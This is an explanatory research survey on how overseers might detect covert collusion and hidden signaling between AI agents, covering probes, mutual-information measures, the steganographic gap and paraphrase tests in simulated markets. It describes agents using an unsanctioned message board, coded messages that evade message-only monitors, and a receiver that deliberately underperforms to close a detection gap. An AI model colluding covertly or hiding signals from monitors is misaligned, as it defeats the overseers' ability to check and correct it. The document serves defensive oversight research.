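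Rare traces should count more than common ones. In an invented example, a site has 10,000 accounts, of which 2,000 share each popular story and five share each obscure page. A standard method weights each link by the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. A popular story gets ln(10,000/2,000) ≈ 1.6 and an obscure page gets ln(10,000/5) ≈ 7.6. Anna and Ben have shared the same three obscure pages, but different popular stories. Carl has shared the same popular story as Anna, but three different obscure pages. The table gives their cosine similarity, the measure used for word embeddings in the previous section.

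| Pair | In common | All links weighted equally | Rare links weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna and Ben** | Three obscure pages | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| **Anna and Carl** | One popular story | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Whether Anna and Ben's overlap is suspicious depends on how often it would happen by chance. The five accounts that share an obscure page form 10 pairs, out of about 50 million pairs on the site. If everyone picks pages independently, a given pair has a 1 in 5 million chance of sharing a given obscure page. But the program compares every pair on every page. If the site has 1,000 obscure pages, chance alone should produce about one pair of accounts that shares two of them. A pair that shares three would appear by chance on only about one such site in 15,000.

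People don't pick pages independently. Anna and Ben may pick the same ones because they read the same blog. Pacheco and colleagues assume only that genuine users are "somewhat independent", and they recommend that a person inspect every cluster before drawing conclusions.

One of their case studies used usernames as the trace. They searched 54 million records from a bot-checking service and found 7,879 accounts linked by shared names. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the same notorious name within five days. Another cluster had six accounts trading seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect political donations from both sides. Anyone reading those six accounts one at a time would have seen two opposing groups.

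Accounts that cluster together are not necessarily malicious or automated. Pacheco and colleagues found people and likely bots working together. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) draws on studies of protesters and grassroots activists as well as propaganda campaigns.

### When copies agree

An agent's traces might include the files it opens, the tools it uses, the addresses it contacts and the decisions it makes. The agents that METR investigated used an unsanctioned message board, so a search for rare addresses that several agents had contacted might have exposed them even if nobody had read the posts.

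Similarity alone would miss agents that divide up the work, since they do different things on purpose. Mutual information is a better measure for this. It is the amount that one agent's action tells an observer about another's:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of the two agents' actions. It is zero if the actions are independent. For two agents that each choose between two equally common actions, the maximum is 1 bit, which they reach if they always agree and also if they always disagree.

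Honest agents can also score highly. Suppose two agents review the same code changes without communicating. Half the changes are sound, and each agent judges 95% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. The agents agree 90.5% of the time, and the mutual information between their verdicts is 0.55 bits. An overseer who knows which changes were sound can remove this effect by analyzing the sound and flawed changes separately, because the mutual information within each group is zero.

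That correction fails if the agents are copies that make the same mistakes. If 5% of flawed changes contain a bug that fools every copy, and the copies judge everything else correctly, the mutual information among flawed changes is 0.29 bits, the most it can be when each agent approves 5% of them. Two colluders who had agreed to approve 5% of the flawed changes would produce the same record. To tell the cases apart, the overseer would have to know about the bug, and an overseer that is another copy would miss it too.

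Two agents can act alike without colluding because something else, such as their training, instructions or task, affects both of them. The more often honest agents would agree anyway, the more this common-cause problem weakens the evidence of collusion. Suppose colluders make the same choice 95% of the time, honest strangers 50% and honest copies 90%. If successive choices are independent, ten matches in a row multiply the odds of collusion by about 600 for strangers (1.9¹⁰) and by only 1.7 for copies (1.056¹⁰).

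Some detectors for AI agents already use behavior alone. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, mention one by Ghanem (2026) for agents that use tools. They object that its tests included no agents that refused an instruction to collude. Without such agents, a detector can score well by recognizing the effects of the instruction rather than collusion itself.

### Looking inside the models

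While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A developer can record these and search them for signs of coordination. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) measured the mutual information between the activations of every pair of agents, then looked for the split into two groups with the least dependence between them. They tested this on twelve small neural networks, divided into three teams of four, that were rewarded for choosing the same action as their teammates. In four of five runs, the first split kept the members of every team together.

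A control experiment illustrates the common-cause problem. Twelve networks were trained separately, with each group of four learning the same fixed rule. Members of a group agreed on 98.4% of their actions, although they had never communicated. A standard method that clusters agents by behavior reported three coalitions. These false coalitions were absent from the networks' activations when each network received different random inputs, but they appeared there when all the networks received the same inputs.

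Berg and colleagues conclude that their method detects real coupling between agents, but their successful test has the same weakness that the control exposed. Teammates in that game received the same target in their input and couldn't send messages. Each trained network's activations depended only on its own input, so any dependence between teammates' activations must have come from the shared targets. The test therefore shows that the method can identify agents that received the same information, but not that it can identify agents that are communicating. Berg and colleagues do warn that mutual information alone can't distinguish direct influence from a shared input.

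Their language-model test used a single small model, not separate agents. They gave it descriptions of two teams and compared its activations at the names Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. The method recovered the teams, but when the stated team labels contradicted the description of who worked with whom, it followed the labels. Applied to a company's agents, it might recover little more than their assigned teams.

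### Instruction or decision?

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* instead scores each agent separately with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. The training examples come from four-member committees in which some members have private instructions to push the wrong option. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

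The best methods scored 0.99 to 1.00 on new committees and on a card game in which one player covertly told another the count. Scores were lower on six other kinds of task, such as code review and news framing. When the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs.

Mohsin and Rahman doubted that such probes were detecting collusion. In the existing tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. They added agents that received the same instruction and a sentence saying they had declined. A probe trained by the published method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second published detector, which they had to rebuild because its code wasn't available, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Both detectors were responding to the instruction. In an early version of the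 benchmark, a probe even flagged every "colluder" that had nobody to collude with.

They then trained two better probes. They trained the first to separate colluders from refusers and other honest agents. They trained the second only on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to join.

| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
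| **Colluders against refusers (AUROC)** | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| **The same messages, with the instruction removed (AUROC)** | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| **Agents that joined against agents that refused, same prompt (AUROC)** | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| **Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms** | 86% | 19% |

The first probe catches more attempts, but it loses most of its ability to recognize colluders once the collusion instruction is removed. The second seems to detect something about the decision itself, but it is still a weak alarm. Adding agents without the instruction to its training examples raised the share of attempts it caught from 19% to 45%. Even then, if one team in a hundred colluded, only about 31% of its alarms would be real.

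Without the instruction, a probe's input is also unlike anything it was trained on, which could account for part of the drop. Mohsin and Rahman therefore trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The first probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but with its old threshold it also falsely flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. The second raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

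Detection also depends on when the overseer checks the record. A rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option reaches 0.990 after the committee has voted, but catches nothing before the vote. Reading the discussion wouldn't have helped much either, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for that option before the vote. Most of those attempts failed, but an overseer would still want to know about them.

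It is unclear how any of this applies to agents that collude without instructions. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion* tested its probes on pairs of agents that, like the pair in *PROVE*, can't send each other enough text to check each other's work. The best method reached 0.73, and three of the five did no better than guessing. The agents put the collusion into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds where it occurred. Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on released episodes of the same kind and got 0.50, while a simple word-counting classifier got 0.89 because the agents had discussed the collusion openly. The two studies used different episodes, so both may be right, but a developer can't tell in advance whether its agents would discuss collusion openly.

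### Subtracting what everyone shares

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, compare agents with one another without labeled examples of collusion. They use a tool that turns activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say. For each pair of agents, they measure how strongly the two share each word internally, then subtract how strongly the pair shares it with the rest of the group. A word shared by every agent probably comes from the task, so the subtraction gives it less weight, just as a popular link would be given less weight.

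Averaged over four models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.92 on committees whose members had the same role, against 0.99 for the labeled probe. It fell to 0.52 when agents had different roles, though in that setting each agent was also observed only once. Two code reviewers share reviewing concepts that a developer on the team lacks, so they look like colluders. Even where the method works, it divides a group of four into two pairs without identifying which pair is colluding.

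Mohsin and Rahman's objection probably applies here too. The colluding pairs had received private instructions that the other agents hadn't, and two agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them might also share words.

Anthropic already watches its deployed models with monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. He says Anthropic wants them because it expects that reading what models write will catch fewer problems as more of their thinking goes unwritten. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A company that rents a closed model can't run such tools itself, because it can't see the activations.

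### Cutting the channel

A developer can rerun its agents to test directly whether a common cause explains their agreement. The simplest way is to compare copies that did the same task in separate runs and couldn't reach each other. Their rate of agreement shows how much agreement comes from the training, instructions and task alone.

Suppose copies in separate runs agree on 90% of decisions and copies in the same run agree on 94%. The extra four points need some explanation other than the agents being copies. If decisions are independent, the overseer would need about 370 from separate runs and 370 from shared runs before the difference reached two standard errors. If copies in separate runs agree on 99% of decisions, communication can raise agreement by at most one point, however closely the agents coordinate.

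Agents in the same run may also agree more because of something peculiar to that run, such as a misleading file they all read. The developer can test this by blocking the agents' messages and keeping everything else the same. If the extra agreement disappears, it depended on the messages, but if it remains, the cause may be the shared surroundings or a channel the overseer doesn't know about. Agents that can see each other's edits to a shared file may not need messages to coordinate, just as firms that follow each other's prices can coordinate without writing to each other.

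A clear result would show that communication affected the agents' behavior, but not that they had done anything wrong, since honest colleagues also agree more after they talk. The overseer would still have to find out whether the communication was legitimate.

A random secret gives stronger evidence. Suppose a coin toss decided the British route each night, and only the man in the Boston steeple saw the result. If the militia defended the right route on 65 nights out of 100, luck alone would produce a result at least that good only about 0.2% of the time. The militia's training couldn't explain it either, because the coin toss was unrelated to it. Likewise, an overseer could randomly choose which of two pieces of work to inspect, tell only one agent, and see whether its partner took more care over that piece. The overseer wouldn't need to understand the agents' messages.

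A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the agents might have a working convention but no reason to share this secret, or they might suspect a test. The overseer also has to make sure the partner can't learn the secret in an innocent way, for instance from the order of the files.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion* originally included this kind of causal condition in its definition of collusion, so that agents colluded only if removing some message would have stopped the harmful action. The researchers dropped the condition because an overseer can't always rerun events, and settled for observing that agents communicated and then acted harmfully. They plan to test causality on their committees, where they can rerun events.

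Molinari and Bettineschi intervened inside the receiver instead of on the channel. In the card game, words associated with the correct count appeared in the colluding receiver's activations in 41% to 62% of hands, depending on the count, compared with at most 10% for an agent that read the same messages with honest instructions. The researchers then swapped the receiver's internal representations of a high count and a low one. After the swap, the receiver read 57% of low counts as high, up from 2%, while swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. This shows that the receiver was using the hidden count, which a correlation between two players' bets could not have shown. But the researchers already knew that there was a signal, what it was about and who was receiving it.

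## Can an overseer expose a convention by comparing insiders with outsiders?

Unlike the researchers in the card-game experiment, an overseer usually doesn't know in advance what a signal is about or who is reading it. It can still compare readers, as van der Does and colleagues did with political tweets. The comparison can be cleaner with AI agents because the overseer can give a logged message to both the agent that originally received it and an outsider doing the same job, then see which one it affects more.

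### What a message is worth to each reader

The traditional way to look for a hidden message is to compare a text with innocent texts of the same kind. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this doesn't work for the reasoning that AI models write down before they answer. To collect a sample of innocent reasoning, an overseer would already have to know which reasoning is innocent. What is normal for one model may also be strange for another. Odd wording is an unreliable sign too, because it can be a harmless effect of training, and hidden content can look ordinary.

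Anwar and colleagues measure usefulness instead. People and machines rarely hide information for its own sake, so hidden information should eventually help somebody do something. The overseer chooses a task with known answers and has the receiver attempt it with and without the message. It then does the same with an outsider of similar ability. Let I_rec be the receiver's improvement from seeing the message and I_sen the outsider's (Anwar and colleagues call the outsider a sentinel). The steganographic gap is

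I_rec − I_sen,

and the normalized gap divides this by the receiver's improvement:

(I_rec − I_sen) / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

Suppose the receiver and the outsider both get 50% of the answers right without the message. With it, the receiver gets 80% right and the outsider 55%. The receiver gains 30 points and the outsider 5, so the gap is 25 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalized gap of 25/30, or 0.83, which means the outsider misses five sixths of that gain.

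The comparison has to account for each reader's starting score. If the outsider had gone from 30% to 60%, it would still be 20 points behind the receiver, but the gap would be zero because both gained 30 points from the message. Subtracting the starting scores can also mislead, because a weak reader often has more to learn from any message. If the outsider had gone from 20% to 60%, the gap would be −10 points, and the overseer might miss a code that gave the receiver a real advantage.

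The amount of hidden information matters less than what the receiver can do with it. Revere's lanterns conveyed a single bit, but that bit would have greatly helped a militia choosing which route to defend. A long coded letter about something irrelevant to the task would produce no gap between insiders and outsiders.

Strictly, I_rec and I_sen are the improvements each kind of reader could achieve by using the message as well as possible, but Anwar and colleagues prompt the models and measure how well they do. If the prompt leads the outsider to perform below its ability, a harmless message looks coded, while the same problem in the receiver hides a real code.

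### Tests on reasoning with a known code

Anwar and colleagues thought current models were still too poor at hiding their reasoning to provide natural test cases, so they created encoded reasoning themselves. The same model wrote and received the text in each test, so they haven't yet tried the measure on two separate agents.

In the first test, a Qwen model reasoned about math problems, general-knowledge questions and coin flips. The receiver saw the plain reasoning, while the outsider saw a version in which the researchers had encoded some of the words. When the outsider was a copy of the same model, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all words encoded. When the outsider was a smaller Qwen model, the gap was negative if few words were encoded, because the reasoning helped that model more than it helped the receiver.

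For the second test, the researchers trained three models to track a coin through a series of flips. The first reasoned in ordinary English, the second used a small private vocabulary, and the third used a larger vocabulary that included the second model's.

| Receiver | Outsider | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger vocabulary** | Ordinary English | 0.92 |
| **Smaller vocabulary** | Ordinary English | 0.70 |
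| **Larger vocabulary** | Smaller vocabulary | 0.29 |
| **Any of the three** | The same model | About 0 |

The outsiders in the second and third rows lacked the same number of code words, yet one missed far more than the other. An overseer therefore can't use the number of unfamiliar words to work out how much an outsider is missing.

Anwar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher, then tested whether readers could recover a secret described in the reasoning. The gap between insiders and outsiders grew with the number of examples, whichever outsider they used. Oddly, the gap was smaller for outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Models from one family may find each other's encoded text easier to read, which would fit Shirnin and Kudelya's results with mixed pairs. But Anwar and colleagues add that GPT-5's stricter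 safeguards might explain the difference instead.

Whether the overseer finds anything can depend on the task. In another test, the encoding changed words but left numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve the math problem, because the outsider could still use the numbers. It rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated. An overseer who tried only the first task would have concluded that outsiders could understand the text as well as insiders. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks, each based on something the overseer has reason to fear, but the overseer still has to think of the right one.

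The outsider can also catch up. When it had more time to reason about the text, the gap shrank and it more often worked out explicitly what the code words meant. The researchers then trained another model to reword the reasoning, without telling it what the code was. They rewarded it for closing the gap and penalized it if the receiver's answers changed. This nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by making the text more useful to the outsider.

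In one of their tests, outsiders could read the encoding. The researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications in a style that hinted at the right decision. Both this model and an outsider without the training then predicted about 88% of the decisions from the summaries. The normalized gap was −1 because the outsider started from a lower score and gained about 22 points, while the trained model gained 11. The normalized gap is hard to interpret when the receiver gains so little.

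A style that outsiders can read may become private with more training. The loan test was based on an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which the model first learned a style that outsiders could read and then, after much more training, a private one. Anwar and colleagues reached only the first stage. A developer who found no gap between insiders and outsiders early in training would have to measure again later.

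### Gaps with no secret behind them

A positive gap shows that the outsider is missing something, but not that anybody hid it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with no secret code involved. The study cut off four models partway through their reasoning on math problems and made them answer immediately, to find out how much of the reasoning they could have done without. On average, Qwen3-30B-Thinking could lose about 91% of its steps and still get the right answer. GPT-4o-mini, answering from the same partial reasoning, could do without only 31% to 34% of the steps. Across the four models and two sets of problems, the difference between the original model and GPT-4o-mini ranged from 9 to 60 percentage points.

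Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 has an affinity for its own style of reasoning, but Qwen3 may also just be better at math than GPT-4o-mini. Unlike the steganographic gap, their measure starts from the first step of the reasoning, so it doesn't subtract what each reader could have answered with no reasoning at all. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing outsiders of different abilities. If the gap persists with a very capable outsider, lack of ability becomes a less likely explanation.

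Agents may also develop a private language because it is efficient. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents had a tight message budget for conveying complicated instructions, such as how to sound a tone near all six faces of an object. In the most successful runs, the agents invented a language, while in the least successful ones they used abbreviated English and ran out of budget. According to *GlossoGen*, most people would struggle to decode the invented messages without a lot of time and context. An outsider would presumably gain little from them, so the gap between insiders and outsiders would be large even though the agents were only saving space.

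An overseer who finds a suspicious gap could ask the agents for a glossary. Honest agents lose little by providing one, and the overseer can check it by giving it to the outsider and measuring the gap again. If the gap closes, the glossary covers whatever was helping the receiver with that task. If it doesn't, the agents may have left something out, or they may be unable to explain their own habits.

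### Putting the message in other words

Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic has used rewording to look for encoded reasoning in its models. Another model paraphrases the reasoning, then Anthropic trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered text and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy performs better, the exact wording may have contained something useful, but the paraphrases may also have lost legitimate steps or been harder to learn from for an unrelated reason. Equal performance doesn't rule out a code either, because a code can survive paraphrasing, or a newly trained model may never learn to use it.

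*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, by Kevin Denamganaï, avoids the retraining by testing the agent that received the message. If a message has only its ordinary meaning, rewording it should not change what the reader does. If a convention gives the exact words another meaning, rewording them should change what the partner does but not what an outsider does. Rewording many human dog whistles would probably have this effect, as it does when "downtown neighborhoods" replaces "inner city".

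The overseer starts with the complete prompt that the partner received during the original run. A second model rewords the latest message while trying to preserve its meaning. The overseer then gives both versions of the message to the partner and to an outsider, several times each. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history, but without the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.

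To compare the two versions, the method uses total variation distance,

½ × Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) is how often the listener takes action a after the original message and q(a) is how often it does so after the reworded one. Suppose a seller keeps its price in 80% of its replies to the original message and lowers it in the other 20%, and rewording reverses these figures. The distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. For a seller whose behavior doesn't change, it is zero.

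With only a few replies, chance will produce some distance. If someone tosses a fair coin five times and then five more, the share of heads in the two sets will differ by about 0.25 on average. Denamganaï's method therefore collects two separate sets of replies to the original message and subtracts the distance between them. Without this correction, an erratic listener would seem more sensitive to wording than a steady one. Partner-Outsider Positive Listening is the partner's corrected distance minus the outsider's.

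### The simulated markets

Denamganaï tested the method in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each market lasted ten hours, and sellers could send each other a message every hour. In some markets, two of the sellers had a bonus that depended on their combined profit. In some of these, the pair also had a planted code by which the wording of one seller's messages signaled whether the other should keep or lower its price.

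There were ten markets of each of five kinds. The table also gives results for two message-only monitors, which judge messages by their text alone. One read only the messages of the seller whose wording could carry the code, and the other read every seller's messages. The last two rows come from the same ten markets, in which the seller also stated a plan that sometimes agreed with the code and sometimes contradicted it.

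| What the pair had | Partner-outsider difference (95% interval) | Markets flagged from one seller's messages | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **Joint bonus** | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Joint bonus and an openly stated plan** | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Joint bonus and code** | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
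| **Code, with a stated plan that agreed** | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **Code, with a stated plan that disagreed** | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference was large wherever there was a code and close to zero elsewhere. In an earlier version of the comparison, rewording changed the partner's behavior by 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000. But that outsider didn't know the partner's previous price, which might have made it act differently for a reason unrelated to the code. Denamganaï repeated the test with an outsider that did know the price and got the 0.59 in the table.

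The test worked even when the partner didn't always follow the code. In a preliminary check, the partner followed it in 35 of 36 hours. When the seller also stated a plan that contradicted the code, the partner followed the code in only 57% of hours, but rewording still had a large effect.

A result near zero would mean little if the outsider ignored all messages. Denamganaï therefore measured how much the outsider's behavior depended on which message it received. In the markets with openly stated plans, this dependence was only 0.05, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.104. A second way of classifying the replies gave 0.14, with an interval more clearly above zero. The outsider apparently paid some attention to the messages, and it may have understood more than it acted on, because a seller has good reason to distrust what a competitor says about prices.

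The rewording could have changed the meaning. A small model judged that 151 of the 160 paraphrases in the later markets preserved it. But the same model had written the paraphrases, and it had recognized only 81% of matching pairs in a preliminary test. Even so, changes in meaning would not easily explain why the outsider was unaffected.

### Why the monitors failed

Both message-only monitors used Claude Haiku 5.5. The first flagged none of the 50 markets. The second flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody was told to collude, but only six of the ten with the code alone. It never identified the right pair.

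The first monitor's task was partly impossible. The script that wrote the messages produced the same mixture whether or not the pair had a code, so even a perfect reader could not have told those markets apart. This is a fair test of whether the behavioral method can find a code that the wording doesn't reveal, but it doesn't show how monitors would do with codes that agents developed themselves and used less neatly.

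It is also debatable whether the second monitor's false alarms were false. The sellers without scripts talked openly about price floors, even in the markets that Denamganaï classified as free of collusion. A competition regulator who read the same messages would probably want to investigate. The monitor may have been right to flag these markets, even though the experimenters had not arranged any collusion in them.

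Denamganaï also gives a mathematical limit on what any message-only monitor can achieve. Let ε be the relative entropy between coded and innocent messages in the same context. Relative entropy measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The monitor's AUROC can be at most

½ + √(ε/2).

If ε is zero, the monitor can only guess. If ε is 0.02, its AUROC can be at most 0.6. This limit rises with more messages because the relative entropies of independent messages add up. After 25 messages with an ε of 0.02 each, the total is 0.5 and the limit reaches 1, so it no longer rules out perfect detection. A monitor that sees only messages is therefore least likely to detect a code that agents use rarely and that closely matches ordinary text. A convention that agents drifted into by accident may well leave larger traces.

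### What the comparison can miss

Rewording doesn't affect a convention that depends on what a message is about. The remark about flour that means "by sea", from the earlier example, is still about flour after someone paraphrases it. The partner and the outsider will each react as they did before, so the difference will be zero. The steganographic gap doesn't have this weakness, because it compares readers of the original message. However, it requires the overseer to choose a relevant task, while Denamganaï's method can use whatever action the agent was already taking.

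A steganographic gap shows that the receiver could get more out of the message than the outsider could, but the gap can be positive even if the receiver never uses the extra information. Partner-Outsider Positive Listening measures a change in the partner's behavior, so it is closer to evidence of coordination. Neither measure detects collusion that needs no signal, as in the markets where the pair's only connection was a joint bonus.

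The outsider's training is harder to choose, because a fresh copy of the partner's model lacks the partner's private instructions but has the same habits. If the convention came from training, the copy may react to the wording just as the partner does, and the difference between their reactions will shrink or disappear. Many monitors could have the same problem, since AISI reports that overseers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If a developer uses its own models for both jobs, the monitor may react as an insider would.

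Denamganaï proposes testing three outsiders. The first would know only the public history, the second would also get a summary of the pair's past exchanges, and the third would be another company's model. If the difference between insiders and outsiders disappears with the second outsider, the convention probably came from the pair's shared history. If it grows with the third, shared training is probably involved. If it stays about the same with all three, a private instruction or channel is more likely. So far Denamganaï has tested only the first kind of outsider.

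A model from another company may react differently for harmless reasons, as GPT-4o-mini did with Qwen3's reasoning. An overseer could allow for this by first measuring how much that model differs from the partner on messages known to be innocent. If the difference is 0.15 on those messages and 0.40 on the suspicious ones, only the remaining 0.25 would need another explanation. This assumes that the innocent messages are otherwise similar to the suspicious ones, so it brings back some of the problems with reference samples that Anwar and colleagues wanted to avoid.

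The market experiment tested only the receiver, because a script did the sending. A partner might react to a phrase that the sender chose for no particular reason, so Denamganaï's claim that a positive result would incriminate both agents seems too strong. In the terms used at the beginning, such a phrase would be a cue and not a signal. To test the sender, an overseer could change the sender's private information, replay its turn and see whether its wording changes in a way that the partner responds to.

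*Emergent Covert Signaling in Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), a proposal on the research archive Zenodo that has no results yet, describes an experiment that would collect evidence about both insiders and outsiders. Agents would negotiate without any instruction to deceive. Researchers would measure how much an agent's messages reveal about its private situation, whether rewording the messages changes their effect, how well a third party understands them, and whether the agents coordinate more than their stated commitments can explain. The proposal also distinguishes steganography from the formation of conventions, strategic ambiguity and deceptive coordination, which call for different evidence.

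The colluding sellers didn't know about the test and didn't try to adapt to it. Anwar and colleagues worry that a receiver that knows about their measure might deliberately do badly to close the gap. They think this would be difficult, because a model that completely ignored its own reasoning would attract attention. To close the gap, the receiver would have to perform about as well as the outsider, and the overseer can keep the outsider's identity secret or use several outsiders. These precautions would help less if the receiver could guess which outsider the overseer was likely to choose.

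Both methods also work only if a message's effect appears while the overseer is watching. A short replay won't show the effect if an agent acts on the signal days later. An overseer can safely replay a proposed price change, but not an action with real consequences, unless it can simulate them.

The evidence for Partner-Outsider Positive Listening comes from one model in one kind of market, using a code that the experimenters supplied. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a convention that agents developed themselves, which is where an overseer would need it most.

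### Rare signals and false alarms

When covert signals are rare, most alarms from comparing insiders with outsiders are false, as they are when searching for coded language. Suppose 10 of 10,000 exchanges between agents are covert, and a test detects 90% of covert exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will catch 9 of the 10 but also flag about 100 innocent exchanges, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real. These error rates are invented. Denamganaï reports averages over 40 replayed messages, which don't show how often the test would be right about a single exchange.

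The table shows what happens when the test improves.

| Covert exchanges detected | Innocent exchanges flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| **100%** | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| **90%** | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| **90%** | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

When covert exchanges are rare, reducing false alarms does far more than catching every exchange to raise the share of alarms that are real. Computer security has had this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every break-in could wrongly flag only about one innocent record in 100,000. If it detected only 70% of the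 break-ins, with the same rate of false alarms, the share of real alarms would fall only to about 58%.

Axelsson also considered the people who have to respond to alarms. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and factories, he suggested that most would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. The share of false alarms from the test in the first row of the table is far higher than that. An AI system could investigate the alarms without getting tired of them, but someone would still have to decide how to act on its reports.

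Replaying every exchange would also take a lot of computing. In the market study, each replayed message required 46 replies, 23 from the partner and 23 from the outsider, so checking all 10,000 exchanges would take 460,000 replies. Replays make more sense for pairs of agents already under suspicion for some other reason.

The overseer can do much better by counting alarms for each pair of agents than by judging each exchange separately. Suppose the 10,000 exchanges come from 100 pairs, with 100 exchanges each, and one pair is responsible for all 10 covert exchanges. An honest pair will set off about one false alarm on average, while the colluding pair will set off about ten alarms. If false alarms are independent, the chance of an honest pair setting off that many is less than one in ten million. But if ten different pairs each signal once, each will set off only about two alarms, as many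 honest pairs will by chance.

False alarms aren't always independent, either. Two agents that have developed an honest shorthand may set off the alarm every time they use it, so their total number of alarms could look like that of the colluding pair. More replays would only confirm that the partner understands something the outsider doesn't. The overseer would have to find out what the shorthand means, for example by asking for a glossary and checking whether the outsider can then understand the messages.
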